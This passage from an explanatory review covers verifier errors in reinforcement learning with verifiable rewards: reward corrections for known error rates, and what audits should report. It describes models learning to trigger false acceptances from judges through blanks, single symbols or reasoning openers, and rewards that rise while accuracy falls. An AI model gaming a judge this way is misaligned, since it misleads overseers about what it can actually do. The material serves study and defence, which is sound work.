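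A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would produce the most false rewards. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts correlated strongly (0.80) with the false rewards each task later produced. The correlation was similar in two other model families, but all the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might find loopholes that these could not.

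### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the training algorithm can adjust the rewards instead of the final score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. Gupta and Joshi report that study's error rates on MATH-500. An LLM verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.50, a d′ of 1.4 and a lenient criterion (c = −0.3). A matching rule accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.90.

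The backward correction applies the same formula as the score correction to each reward:

corrected reward = (reward − false-acceptance rate) / J

For the LLM verifier, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. On average, a correct answer then earns exactly 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect verifier. But when J is small, dividing by it makes individual rewards very large and training unstable.

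The forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate. It gives an accepted answer a weight equal to that rate (0.162 here) and a rejected answer a weight equal to that rate minus one (−0.838). The weights average zero for correct answers and −J for wrong ones. The algorithm therefore directly lowers only the probability of wrong answers, and correct answers become more likely because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one.

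Neither correction has any effect if applied before the algorithm standardises the rewards within each group. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant the correction added or multiplied by, so the model would get exactly the uncorrected signal. Cai and colleagues therefore use their corrected values instead of the standardised ones. They estimate the false-rejection rate during training by having a small LLM recheck a random sample of the answers rejected by a matching rule.

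According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. When Zhu and Kang trained a model on wrong reference answers taken from its own mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

Nobody has tested either correction against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger, and there is little reason to expect either to work. Both treat all accepted answers to a question alike, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts still gets as much credit as a correct one.

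### What an audit should report

The training record alone can't show whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases. In one, every answer the verifier accepts is correct. In the other, the verifier accepts the same answers, but some are wrong. The rewards, updates and model outputs have the same distribution in both cases, so no monitor that relies only on them can tell the cases apart.

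The reward can also rise while accuracy falls. If a judge accepts 80% of a model's answers and 10% of those are wrong, 72% of all the answers are both accepted and correct. If it later accepts 90% and 30% of those are wrong, the share that is both accepted and correct falls to 63%. Detecting this requires checking a sample of the accepted answers against outside evidence. Finding no mistakes in a random sample of 200 would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

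In their reporting protocol, Gupta and Joshi ask for both error rates, or J with an interval, measured on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. Measuring only at the start would miss any trigger the model learns later. In one study they cite, a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%.

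The protocol also calls for adversarial tests of any judge that is itself a model, including content-free answers such as blanks, single symbols and reasoning openers. Such answers may not appear at the start in the output of the model being trained. The tests need to be repeated after any repair to the judge. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained judges to reject the symbols that had fooled them. This prevented all eight collapses seen earlier, but a new search found other symbols that the repaired judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

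A higher benchmark score after training doesn't by itself show that the judge was reliable. Training with random rewards once raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, though the model may have already seen the test questions. Researchers should publish a trusted measure of accuracy beside the training reward, and include a run with random rewards for comparison.
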